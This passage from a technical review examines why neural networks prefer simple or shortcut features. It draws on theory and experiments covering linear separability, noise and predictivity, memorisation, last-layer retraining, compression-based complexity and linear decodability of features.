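The result for the lazy regime, in which the NTK stays fixed, is narrower and covers only the hardest case above, with the linear coordinate equal to γy. The dimension d must be large, and γ must lie between 7 and a small multiple of √d. If that multiple were 0.1, d would have to exceed 4,900. The theorem guarantees that the predicted label follows the linear coordinate, although the output itself may change. The linear coordinate also has an advantage in magnitude, because it is at least seven times as large as any other.

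Both theorems require a linear feature that separates the classes. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) drop this requirement for networks that start from very small weights. Early in training, the units that grow fastest line up with the few directions in which a single unit's response best matches the labels. The number of these directions depends on the data, not on the network's width.

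For data with an XOR-like pattern in two dimensions, there are four such directions. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that the network keeps only these in the long run. Their proof assumes that a network with four units does so, which they checked by experiment. In a network with 4,096 hidden units, nearly all the units lined up as predicted. That test shows that units cluster, but not that they ignore other dimensions, because its inputs had only two coordinates.

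In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024), a network learned the distance from the centre of a plane, which needs two directions and a nonlinear rule, instead of a linear feature along a single direction. This happened when the linear feature lay along a direction to which the architecture responds weakly. Dimension and linearity do not predict this result without information about the architecture.

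### Measurements on image data

Morwani and colleagues tested their definition on four image datasets. They used a frozen ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to turn each image into 2,048 numbers, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on these numbers. In the feature-learning regime, they took the main directions of the first layer's weights as the small subspace. They combined one image's component in this subspace with the remainder of another image, and checked how often the network still predicted the first image's label.

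| Dataset | Directions kept | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with remainder exchanged | New model trained on remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 89.9% |
| Stacked MNIST and CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 99.0% |

The networks made little use of the remainder, although another model could classify most images correctly from it alone. The results match the definition only approximately, because exchanging the remainder changed the raw outputs by 25% to 39%.

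In the lazy regime, the first layer's weights didn't concentrate in a few directions. Morwani and colleagues instead searched for a subspace of the input that was enough for correct predictions and left the rest of the input uninformative. They found subspaces of 1 to 15 directions. When they swapped the rest of one input with that of another, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 68.3% on the ten-class dataset and by less than 3 percentage points on the other three.

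A linear classifier would also use one direction for two classes and at most ten for ten classes, so finding so few directions is less surprising than it looks. Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet, so pretraining had already shaped the 2,048 numbers to separate its classes. A single direction among those numbers can also be a very complicated function of the pixels. The experiment therefore shows how a small network uses ready-made features, not that a whole image classifier depends on few directions of the image. When Morwani and colleagues added layers to the small network, its weights still became concentrated in fewer directions during training, but the effect was weaker in the early layers.

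### A second model from the ignored directions

The definition suggests a way to make a network use more features. Morwani and colleagues train one model, remove the main directions of its first layer from every input, and train a second model on what is left. They call this method OrthoP, for orthogonal projection, and average the two models' outputs. For the data in their main theorem, they prove that the first model uses only the linear coordinate and the second uses only the other coordinates.

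On the image datasets, the two models still made mostly the same mistakes, even though the second model had no access to the first model's main directions. Morwani and colleagues took the model with fewer errors and counted the share of its errors that the other model avoided. On the two-class Imagenette data, this share was 4% for two independently trained models and 21% with OrthoP. On Waterbirds, it rose from 3% to 15%.

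Averaging the two OrthoP models gave better accuracy under random noise than averaging two independently trained models. But the noise was added to the 2,048 pretrained features, so this result doesn't show whether averaging the OrthoP models helps when a shortcut stops matching the label. The Waterbirds accuracies don't show this either, because Morwani and colleagues weighted each group of birds by its share of the training data. Birds on the "wrong" background therefore had little effect on the reported accuracy.

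### Parities of controlled length

Paren varies the size of a feature directly. Each feature is the parity of a randomly chosen half of the bits in a d-bit string. A model has to find the right half among 70 possibilities when d is 8, 12,870 when d is 16 and 705,432 when d is 22. Paren sets predictivity separately, by making the parity disagree with the label in a chosen share of examples. An input can contain several such features side by side.

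Paren compared a transformer that reads one bit at a time with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network. Within 10,000 training steps, the MLP reliably learned noiseless parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The table gives the longest parity, among the even lengths tested, on which the transformer reached at least 99% test accuracy.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps | Steps in proportion to data |
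|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 14 bits | 14 bits |
| 8,000 | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| 24,000 | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| 80,000 | 10 bits | 18 bits |
| 240,000 | not tested | 20 bits |
| Fresh examples at every step | 8 bits | not tested |

With a fixed number of training steps, more data eventually made the transformer worse, because training was too slow to fit the larger set. On 18-bit parities with 80,000 examples, it got only 51% of the training set right. With 2,400 examples, it memorised them, reaching 99% accuracy on the training set but 54% on the test set. More data helped when the number of steps grew with it, so that each example appeared about 320 times. The length of parity that a network can learn therefore depends on the training budget as well as the architecture.

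Another experiment tested whether a model would use one strong feature when five weak ones were available. Each weak feature had a predictivity of 60% and a length of 2, 4 or 6 bits. The strong feature had a predictivity of 100% and a length of 2 to 14 bits. With 8,000 examples, both the MLP and the transformer reached about 99.9% accuracy on the training set, but they struggled to use the strong feature when it had 10 bits or more. When the weak features had only 2 bits each, the difficulty began at 14 bits. A majority vote of the weak features is right only 68% of the time, which can't account for the training accuracy, so the models must have memorised many examples. When fresh examples at every step made memorisation impossible, the MLP improved throughout, while the transformer often did worse.

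When Paren varied length and predictivity together, the transformer was less sensitive to noise than the MLP and more sensitive to length. Larger training sets widened both differences. The MLP tended to memorise noisy examples, but it gained more than the transformer from extra data when the parity was long and nearly noiseless.

In this design, length changes more than dimension. Going from 8 to 16 bits doubles the total number of coordinates and the number of relevant ones, but it also raises the parity's degree, sensitivity and leap from 4 to 8. The transformer may therefore struggle with long features because they are more nonlinear. One of Paren's side results comes from runs that placed 6 to 12 bits of pure noise beside an 8-bit parity with 4 relevant bits, which changed only the total number of coordinates. The added bits usually had a smaller effect, and mattered most when data were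 scarce.

Paren acknowledges that its comparison between architectures is also limited. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP. It was also trained with a lower learning rate and with weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), neither of which the MLP had. Paren chose the sizes so that both models would succeed on some lengths and fail on others. The results therefore compare two particular training set-ups, and the differences may not come from architecture alone.

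### Noisy inputs and simpler substitutes

Peters and colleagues also found that transformers handle noise on parities well compared with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time. But they show that parity is a special case. When noise flips input bits, the function that best predicts the label from the noisy input often differs from the one that produced the label, though the two are the same for parities and for majority votes of an odd number of inputs.

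For most other functions, the best predictor is simpler than the target. Peters and colleagues derive the size of this difference for a random function of many bits. If noise flips a quarter of the bits, flipping a single input bit changes the best predictor's output about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for the target. They also trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that depended on at least five of ten inputs. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but generally failed to recover the target when it differed much from the best predictor.

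This failure alone doesn't show simplicity bias, because a model that minimises its error should learn the better predictor. Peters and colleagues therefore built a target that was almost as accurate on noisy data as a much less sensitive substitute. Transformers still learned the substitute. Adding a loss term that rewarded sensitivity let them learn the target, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range. LSTMs also failed to learn the target, but they memorised the training data instead. The target and its substitute differ in sensitivity, so the experiment is evidence about nonlinearity more than about the number of inputs.

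## Noise level and predictivity

A feature can also be easy because it contains little noise, but "noise" has three meanings in this literature. The feature may point to the wrong label in some examples, as a water background does behind a land bird. Its values may vary within a class, as the colour of water does between photographs. Or the rest of the input may vary in ways unrelated to the feature or the label. These kinds of noise affect training differently, and predictivity measures only part of the difference.

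### Errors and spread

Suppose a feature z follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of +μ in one class and −μ in the other, as in the artificial data of Hermann and colleagues. The sign of z gives the right label whenever y·z is positive. Since y·z equals μ plus a standard normal variable, this happens with probability

predictivity = Φ(μ) = ½(1 + erf(μ/√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and erf is the error function. Predictivity is 50% when μ is 0 and 84% when μ is 1, and a predictivity of 90% requires a μ of about 1.28. If the standard deviation is σ instead of 1, μ/σ replaces μ.

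Two features with the same predictivity can carry different amounts of information. If a feature is always +1 or −1 and is wrong in 10% of examples, its value doesn't indicate which examples those are. A normally distributed feature with a μ of 1.28 is also wrong 10% of the time, but its value is mostly near zero when it is wrong, so a model can rely on it less in those cases. If the classes are equally common, the first feature leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each label and the second leaves 0.35.

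Errors in a feature slow learning from the first step. A linear model's first gradient depends on the average of y·z, the label times the feature. For a feature that takes values ±1 and matches the label in a share p of examples, this average is 2p − 1, or 0.8 when p is 90%. Symmetric spread in the feature's values leaves the average unchanged, so it doesn't slow the first step. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses the same factor in a theorem for the NTK regime, where the network learns the shortcut first if βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀. Here βₛ and β꜀ measure the strength of the shortcut and core signals, and α measures how closely the shortcut follows the label. If α is the shortcut's predictivity, the shortcut's signal must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature's to be learned first at 90% predictivity, and more than five times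 as strong at 60%.

In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023) prove that a feature's spread matters later in training for a two-layer network trained with squared-error loss. Each input is the sum of a core vector, a shortcut vector and random noise. In the first steps, the shortcut's contribution grows with its squared magnitude times the difference between its frequencies in the two classes. Once the nearly linear early phase of training has converged, the dominant feature is determined by the noise-to-signal ratio R = σ/‖v‖, the spread along a feature divided by its magnitude. If very few examples contradict the shortcut, the two features are like two measurements of the same quantity, and the squared error is lowest when the more precise one gets most of the weight. The core feature's contribution on majority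 examples is then at most about √2·Rₛ/R꜀. When the core feature's ratio R꜀ is ten times the shortcut's ratio Rₛ, this limit is 0.14, compared with a target output of 1.

Networks can rely on a noisier feature if it has other advantages. Shah and colleagues trained networks that relied on a linear feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored slab features that were always right. Hermann and colleagues found that networks also favored a less predictive feature when its signal was amplified enough.

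Predictivity can also understate how reliable a feature is when there are more than two classes. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network to classify photographs of automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs, each joined to a handwritten digit. The photograph determined the label completely. The digit 1 appeared only with automobiles and cats, so its predictivity was only about 50%, but in training it always correctly ruled out trucks and dogs. When Du tested the network on images that broke this pairing, it classified 99.7% of the images containing a 1 as automobiles or cats, and 99% of the dogs among them as cats.

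### Frequency and within-cluster variance

Lim and colleagues show how spread changes the solution that training reaches. In their model, the data form clusters. Each cluster has a share π of the examples and a centre at distance m from the origin, and the average variance within clusters is s. When the centres are at right angles, the direction of each centre is an eigenfunction of the linear kernel, with the eigenvalue s + πm² given earlier.

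The final weight w, also given earlier, follows from the squared error. A direction with weight w adds sw² to the average error, because it passes the spread of every example through to the output. It also leaves an error of π(1 − mw)² on its own cluster. The sum is smallest when

w = πm/(s + πm²).

The drawback of the spread affects the whole dataset, while the benefit is limited to one cluster, so a rare cluster gets a smaller weight.

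The table applies these formulas to two clusters with centres of length 1, one holding 45% of the data and the other 5%.

| Variance within clusters | Eigenvalues | Ratio of learning speeds | Final weights | Ratio of final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 and 0.05 | 9 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 and 0.25 | 2.6 | 0.69 and 0.20 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1.45 and 1.05 | 1.4 | 0.31 and 0.05 | 6.5 |

Without spread, the model learns the common cluster's direction nine times as fast but ends up with equal weights, because it can fit every example exactly. Frequency therefore affects the final weights only when there is noise. Adding spread narrows the gap in speed and widens the gap in final weight, so a feature's lead early in training can be a poor predictor of how much the trained model relies on it.

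The formula for the final weights describes the best linear function for the data, so it doesn't depend on the NTK staying fixed. But it does assume squared-error loss and a very large dataset. Lim and colleagues criticise earlier kernel theories, including that of Hermann and colleagues, for assuming that the variance is small, which removes the effect of frequency on the final weights.

Lim and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-layer ReLU network with four clusters in a plane. When the variance was very small, changing the clusters' shares of the data didn't move the decision boundary. When the variance was larger, the boundary tilted to favour the common clusters.

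Their tests on photographs are less conclusive. They measured how closely a set of labels g matches the top eigenvectors of the network's kernel matrix K, using the score gᵀKg/(‖g‖²‖K‖). They call this score availability, but Hermann and colleagues define availability differently. For a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, they compared the true labels with "shortcut labels". On Waterbirds, the shortcut label was "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water. These labels aligned better with the kernel than the true labels did, and agreed with the network's test predictions slightly more often (83% against 82%). On CelebA, agreement was 95.3% for the shortcut labels and 95.1% for the true labels.

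However, Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by looking at the network's test predictions, which guaranteed some agreement. The choice was also close, since the network correctly classified 47% of the waterbirds on land. The same procedure would have given the true labels if this figure had been just over 50%.

Pretraining reversed the result on photographs of cats and dogs in which 95% of the cats were dark and 95% of the dogs were light. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch followed the shortcut label, and its kernel aligned better with that label. A pretrained network followed the true labels, and its kernel aligned better with them. Noise and frequency in the training data can't explain this difference, because the data were the same.

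### Controlling the margin when the core feature is noisy

The same theory explains why controlling margins doesn't always remove a shortcut. A strong penalty on the output keeps it near zero, where every example has the same weight in the gradient. The direction of the solution then depends on averages over the whole dataset, as it does under squared-error loss, so common clusters keep their advantage. A penalty of 1.0 was enough to make the boundary in the four-cluster plane match the one from squared error. ResNet-18 networks trained with a penalty of 0.1 also fitted the shortcut labels slightly better than the true ones, but this evidence has the same weaknesses.

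This seems to conflict with the finding of Puli and colleagues that uniform margins lead a linear model to use the core feature alone. But in their data, the core feature has no spread. Suppose instead that the core feature equals y plus noise of variance v, and that a shortcut of ±1 is right in 90% of examples, with its errors independent of the noise. The weights that minimise the squared error are

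core: 0.36/(0.36 + v), shortcut: 0.8v/(0.36 + v).

When v is zero, the core feature gets a weight of 1 and the shortcut gets 0, which agrees with Puli and colleagues. When v is 0.45, both get 0.44, although the core feature is right 93% of the time and the shortcut only 90%. Here, using both features lowers the expected error as long as new data resemble the training data, so no adjustment of margins can make the shortcut useless. The shortcut becomes harmful only when its relation to the label changes.

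### Unrelated variation and memorisation

Puli and colleagues showed that a model can use unrelated variation to memorise the exceptions to a shortcut, even when the core feature has no spread. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) combines this variation with the other two kinds of noise. In its simulation, 100 coordinates carry the core feature with a variance of 100, and another 100 carry the shortcut with a variance of 1. The shortcut matches the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples.

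Averaging the core feature's 100 coordinates reduces its variance to 1, so by the formula above it predicts the label correctly 84% of the time. Averaging the shortcut's coordinates in the same way identifies its value almost without error, so its predictivity is 90%. A model that follows the shortcut must memorise about 300 exceptions, compared with about 480 for a model that follows the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend to learn whichever solution needs less memorisation.

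In one experiment, logistic regression models were trained on random ReLU features, with extra weight on the minority. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. Large models did worse than small ones only when the core feature's variance was at least as large as the shortcut's. They also did no worse than small ones when the shortcut carried no signal.

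Sagawa and colleagues also prove a version of this for a linear model with separate noise coordinates. To classify every training example correctly, a model that uses only the shortcut needs weights whose squared length grows with the number of exceptions. If the model uses only the core feature, the squared length grows with the size of the dataset, because the feature's spread makes it misclassify some examples in every group. The maximum-margin classifier gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong when at most one example in 2,001 contradicts the shortcut, the shortcut has very little spread, and there are enough noise coordinates.

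If memorisation is the cause, removing majority examples should help, because it leaves fewer examples to memorise where the core feature predicts the wrong label. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with extra weight on the minority.

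### Noise in learned representations

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training a new last layer can often recover the core feature from a network that relies on a shortcut. According to *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022), this method works reliably only when the core feature's noise is small relative to the shortcut's.

They analyse a two-layer linear network. The label equals the core signal plus noise of variance η꜀², and the shortcut equals the label plus noise of variance ηₛ² in each coordinate. The best predictor on the training data gives the core signal a share

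a = ηₛ²/(η꜀² + ηₛ²)

of the total weight and the shortcut the rest. If the shortcut's noise variance is four times the core feature's, a is 0.8. If the variances are reversed, a is 0.2.

In the test data, the shortcut is only noise. If the hidden layer has combined the two features into one direction, retraining the last layer can rescale that direction but can't separate them. When a is 0.2, restoring the core signal to full weight means multiplying the combined direction by 5, which gives the shortcut's noise a weight of 4. In general, this rescaling raises the lowest possible error by a factor of 1 + η꜀²/ηₛ², which is 1.25 when a is 0.8 and 5 when a is 0.2. Ye and colleagues prove that this factor is an upper limit when the core feature is less noisy than the shortcut. When the core feature is noisier, they prove a lower limit on the error that can also grow with η꜀²/ηₛ².

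They tested this on stacked digits and photographs by flipping between 0% and 20% of the labels for each feature. They started from a pretrained ResNet-18 and measured how further training changed the accuracy of a retrained last layer. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 percentage points when the photograph was less noisy than the digit, and fell by up to 12 points when the photograph was noisier. On Waterbirds, where the background was wrong in 5% of examples, further training improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points without label noise. It was already harmful at 6% label noise, and at 10% it reduced worst-group accuracy by 5.5 points.

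The CelebA results don't show the same threshold. The shortcut was wrong in 6% of CelebA examples, but training still helped slightly when 10% of the labels were wrong. The theory also models noise as spread, while the experiments introduce errors, so the experiments support the general trend better than the exact condition.

To protect some features from the labels, Ye and colleagues freeze the directions in which the pretrained features vary most and train the rest of the network as usual. With 10% label noise on Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy after retraining from 87.6% to 92.4%. Without label noise, it lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 94.5%.

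Retraining is hardest when the shortcut has no noise. In Du's four-class experiment, where the shortcut was a digit, training a new last layer raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, but a network trained on the photographs alone reached 88%. The original network still distinguished vehicles from animals with 97% accuracy. Most of what it had lost was the ability to distinguish similar classes, which the digit had made unnecessary.

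### Trading complexity against errors

The theories above rank features by their noise and frequency, without counting how hard each one is to compute. The compression model of Marty and colleagues counts both in bits. In this two-part code, the total cost of a rule for N training examples is

total = L + N·c,

where L is the cost of describing the rule and c is the average cost of correcting its prediction for one label. A simple rule with costs L₁ and c₁ gives way to a more complex and more accurate one with costs L₂ and c₂ when N exceeds (L₂ − L₁)/(c₁ − c₂).

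For example, suppose a core feature predicts every label but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut. If the shortcut is wrong in 25% of examples, it leaves 0.81 bits per label to encode, and the core feature gives the shorter total description after about 1,200 examples. That switch comes at about 2,100 examples if the shortcut is wrong in 10% of them, and at about 12,400 if it is wrong in 1%. The kind of noise matters too. A normally distributed shortcut that is also wrong 10% of the time leaves only 0.35 bits per label, so it gives the shorter total description up to about 2,900 examples.

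To estimate L for a neural network, Marty and colleagues shuffle all other features and train networks on larger and larger samples. They use each network to predict the next batch of labels, and add up the extra bits it needs compared with the final network. A rule is therefore simple in this sense if a network can learn it from few examples.

The predicted switches between features were tested in small fully connected networks that sorted handwritten digits into those below 5 and the rest. In one test, the digit's shape determined the label, and its colour matched the label 75% of the time. As predicted, the networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when data were plentiful. When colour was noisier, they switched to shape with less data.

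In another test, more data instead made the networks less robust. Shape was right only 85% of the time, and colour alone was useless because its meaning differed between two equally common environments. A pattern of 32 black or white pixels at the edge of the image revealed the environment, but each environment had 50 such patterns to memorise. The networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the patterns once they had enough examples. Increasing the number of patterns delayed this switch. As in the calculation with a noisy core feature, even unlimited data doesn't remove a shortcut that improves predictions on the training distribution.

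Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is good evidence that complexity and predictivity combine roughly as the code implies, at least in small networks on simple images. But Marty and colleagues measure complexity by training the same kind of network on each feature separately. The theory therefore predicts when a network will switch, but doesn't explain why shape takes more examples to learn than colour. The theory also compares rules that each use a different feature, whereas the networks used a mixture of features near the switching point.

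## Linear decodability before training

Marty and colleagues train a separate network on each feature, but it takes less compute to examine a network before any training. Even with random weights, a network turns each image into a pattern of activations, from which a linear classifier can often decode some of the image's features. On this account, a feature is easy if a linear classifier can decode it before training, and a network that could use several features will rely most on the one that is easiest to decode.

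Hermann and Lampinen tested this idea on two convolutional image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50. They trained linear probes, which they call decoders, on one layer's activations at a time. For each feature, they tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and kept the decoder that did best on held-out images. The features varied independently in the decoders' images, so a decoder couldn't use an object's colour to predict its shape.

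### Letters and coloured shapes

In one dataset, Navon, each image shows a large letter built from small copies of another letter. The large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture. The other dataset, Trifeature, contains 100,000 images, each showing one object at a random position and angle. The object has one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours.

In the untrained networks, colour was the most decodable of the Trifeature features, followed by shape and then texture. Colour could be decoded perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. On the Navon images, decoding accuracy for both letters was above 60% at that layer of AlexNet but only about 25% in ResNet-50, where guessing would give 4.3%. Decodability also fell through AlexNet's later, fully connected layers. When Hermann and Lampinen trained the networks to classify one feature,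 that feature became more decodable unless its decodability was already at the maximum. The irrelevant features became less decodable but stayed above chance.

They then made two features determine the label equally well. After training on images where colour and shape were redundant, colour was much more decodable than shape. When shape and texture were redundant, shape was more decodable than texture. In both architectures, the feature that was more decodable before training was therefore also more decodable afterwards. The other feature sometimes became less decodable than in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

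These results fit the proposal, but they cover only two pairs of features, and other accounts could predict the same order. For example, colour might be easier because any single pixel of the object reveals it. The test also measured decodability after training, so it doesn't show how much the networks' outputs depended on each feature.

In another test, one feature determined the label and a second matched it only some of the time. Raising the second feature's correlation with the label had little effect on its decodability, which generally stayed at or below its level in the untrained network. It rose slightly above that level only when the feature matched the label 90% of the time.

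### An easy feature against XOR

Hermann and Lampinen measured how much a five-layer MLP relied on a linear feature and an XOR feature. Half of its 32 binary inputs carried the linear feature and the other half carried the XOR feature. The XOR feature matched the label in 90% of examples, while the linear feature's predictivity varied from 50% to 100%. They trained the MLP on 256 examples and tested it on data in which only one of the features was informative.

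The network relied on XOR when the linear feature had low predictivity. But it preferred the linear feature when that feature was 80% predictive, even though XOR was 90% predictive. In a run with the linear feature at 65%, a decoder could read the linear feature from the untrained network's last hidden layer with about 75% accuracy, but could not read XOR above chance. The network learned the linear feature first and later shifted towards XOR, though it still used XOR less than 80% of the time.

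When the linear feature suppressed XOR, even a nonlinear decoder trained on 2,048 examples recovered XOR only slightly better than a linear decoder did. Individual inputs were easier to recover, with around 80% accuracy even when their feature didn't predict the label. The network therefore kept much of the information about individual inputs, but not the combination of them that XOR requires.

The small training set may have contributed to this preference. Paren ran a similar contest between an 8-bit parity with 85% predictivity and a second parity that ranged from 6 to 12 bits and from 50% to 100% predictivity. With at least 80,000 examples, both the MLP and the transformer learned to use the better feature in every combination. Decodability before training doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so it can't predict when more data will change a network's preference.

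### What the measure combines

A feature can be decodable for several of the reasons in the earlier sections. Suppose a feature z is +1 or −1, and n activations each carry it at magnitude a, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. The best linear readout gives the right value with probability

Φ(a√n/σ).

With one activation, a magnitude of 1 and a noise level of 1, the decoder's accuracy is 84%. Tripling the magnitude, using nine activations instead of one, or cutting the noise to a third would each raise it to 99.9%. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone which of these changes made the feature easier to read.

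Decodability also depends on how the feature relates to the inputs and on the network's activation function. A linear unit carries no trace of XOR, which has zero correlation with each input. A ReLU unit that adds two ±1 inputs, however, outputs

½(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂),

and the last term is XOR. A layer of random ReLU units therefore makes XOR partly readable before the network has learned anything.

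A linear decoder can recover almost any smooth function of the input from a wide enough random network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two hidden numbers through 256 random cosine functions and then through a random ReLU network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear decoder recovered both numbers almost perfectly, yet the two numbers explained only about 20% of the variance in the activations of wide random networks. If a network is so wide that every feature is linearly decodable, we can't use decodability to rank the features.

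Decodability can also miss a difference in magnitude that affects gradient descent. In the earlier example, two noiseless inputs equal to 3y and y are equally decodable, since the label can be recovered perfectly from either. But a linear model trained from zero weights gets 90% of its output from the larger input. Kernel eigenvalues would differ between the two, because they depend on magnitude. Decodability also leaves out predictivity, since the decoder predicts the feature's own value and not the label. It therefore doesn't measure how much predictivity a network will give up for an easier feature.

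Decodability may thus predict a network's preference well without explaining it. If enlarging an object makes its colour both more decodable and more influential, the magnitude account explains the result as well as decodability does. Hermann and Lampinen recommend using decodability to find out, with little computation, which features a model might use, and prediction is enough for that purpose.

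Some theory supports examining the untrained network. *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (2022) proves that a fully connected network can't learn a yes-or-no function by noisy gradient descent in a practical (polynomial) number of steps if it has no noticeable alignment with the function before training. But the theorem concerns whether a network can learn a function at all, so it doesn't predict which of two learnable features the network will use.

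### The effect of the training method

The same untrained network can learn to rely on different features depending on the optimiser. In the bright-pixel experiment of Dragutinović and colleagues, networks trained with SGD and Muon relied on different features of the same images. Decodability before training is the same for both optimisers, so it can't account for the difference.

The effect of the starting weights also depends on the optimiser. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the initial random weights in a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. With SGD at a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for small initial weights to 58.6% for large ones, although every network fitted the training data almost perfectly. With Adam, the range was only 4.3 percentage points. A standard, well-tuned version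 of SGD removed the difference.

These networks normalise their activations, so multiplying the initial weights by a constant should hardly change what a linear decoder can decode. Two networks with nearly the same initial decodability can therefore end training with very different accuracy. Das and colleagues didn't measure reliance on individual features, though, so their result is only indirect evidence about feature preference.

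### Extractability before fine-tuning

For a pretrained model, "before training" can mean before fine-tuning on a new task. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether features that are easier to extract before fine-tuning have more influence on the fine-tuned model. They fine-tuned language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In one task, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and a shortcut was whether the sentence began with a word such as "often".

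They measured extractability with a bit count similar to Marty and colleagues', so a feature counts as easy to extract if a classifier learns it from few examples. They then added examples that had the shortcut but not the core feature, and found the smallest share of them at which the model performed almost perfectly. The model needed fewer of these examples when the core feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut, with a rank correlation across 20 datasets of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5.

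This evidence supports the general idea, but Lovering and colleagues didn't measure linear decodability. They let all the model's weights change while measuring extractability, so their measure partly reflects how fast the model learns each feature. They also note that they haven't shown extractability causes the preference. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies their method to GPT-2 and reports the same kind of bias when reinforcement learning replaces ordinary fine-tuning.

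### Decodability after training

Training sometimes barely improves decodability. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compares a trained molecule-processing network with an untrained copy. For drug-likeness, the decoder's score was 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. Molecular size and weight were slightly easier to decode from the untrained network.

*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that retraining only the last layer can change how much the output depends on a feature without changing how decodable the feature is from earlier layers.

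A network can also compute two features equally well but represent one much more strongly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained MLPs to compute an easy feature and a hard one, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The features were independent, and the trained networks computed both perfectly on new data.

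*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) measures the strength of each feature by predicting the activations from the feature's value and calculating how much of the total variance this explains. This reverses the usual decoding, which predicts the feature from the activations. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

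Learning order explains only part of this gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the parity first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. A second reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. It can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and each way needs different intermediate patterns. Much of the variance may then come from these patterns instead of the final value.

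To check this, they counted the variance explained by every combination of the parity's four inputs. The gap remained large when the network learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the parity first. This count somewhat overstates the variance explained by the hard feature, because it includes activations that only copy one of the four inputs.

The bias towards easy features isn't universal. Lampinen and colleagues also trained image models to classify colour, shape and texture at the same time. Convolutional networks without residual connections, which let information skip layers, represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which have these connections, represented shape most strongly even though they learned colour faster. When each image contained three objects and each feature had only two possible answers, ResNets represented colour and texture more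 strongly than shape.

How strongly a representation encodes each feature can affect which one a later classifier uses. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the representations of MLPs that already computed an easy feature and a harder one, both equally predictive of the new label. When the features' predictivity was low, the classifiers used both equally, but as it rose they increasingly relied on the easy one. A difference in linear decodability is an unlikely cause, since the original MLPs read both features from their last hidden layer with a linear output. Signal magnitude is a better explanation, because highly predictive features are nearly redundant, and gradient descent then favours the one that contributes more to the activations.

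### The computation a visual feature needs

Decoding from every layer can show how much processing a feature needs. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, applied this approach to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They extracted 10,000 features as directions in the activations just before the output layer. Their complexity score is

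K = 1 − the average, over layers, of the information about the feature that a linear decoder can extract.

If each layer is scored by how readable the feature is there, with 1 meaning completely readable, a feature that scores 1 at every layer has a complexity of 0. One that becomes readable only at the last of ten layers has a complexity of 0.9. Ordinary mutual information wouldn't distinguish the two features, because even an encrypted image contains all the information in the original.

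The simple features included sky, lines and watermarks, while the complex ones included ears, whiskers and insect legs. Complex features tended to become decodable later in training, and the correlation between complexity and the time this took was nearly 0.5. Fel and colleagues also measured each feature's importance by its average contribution to the network's output. At the end of the first epoch, importance was not clearly related to complexity, but by epoch 90 the simpler features were generally more important.

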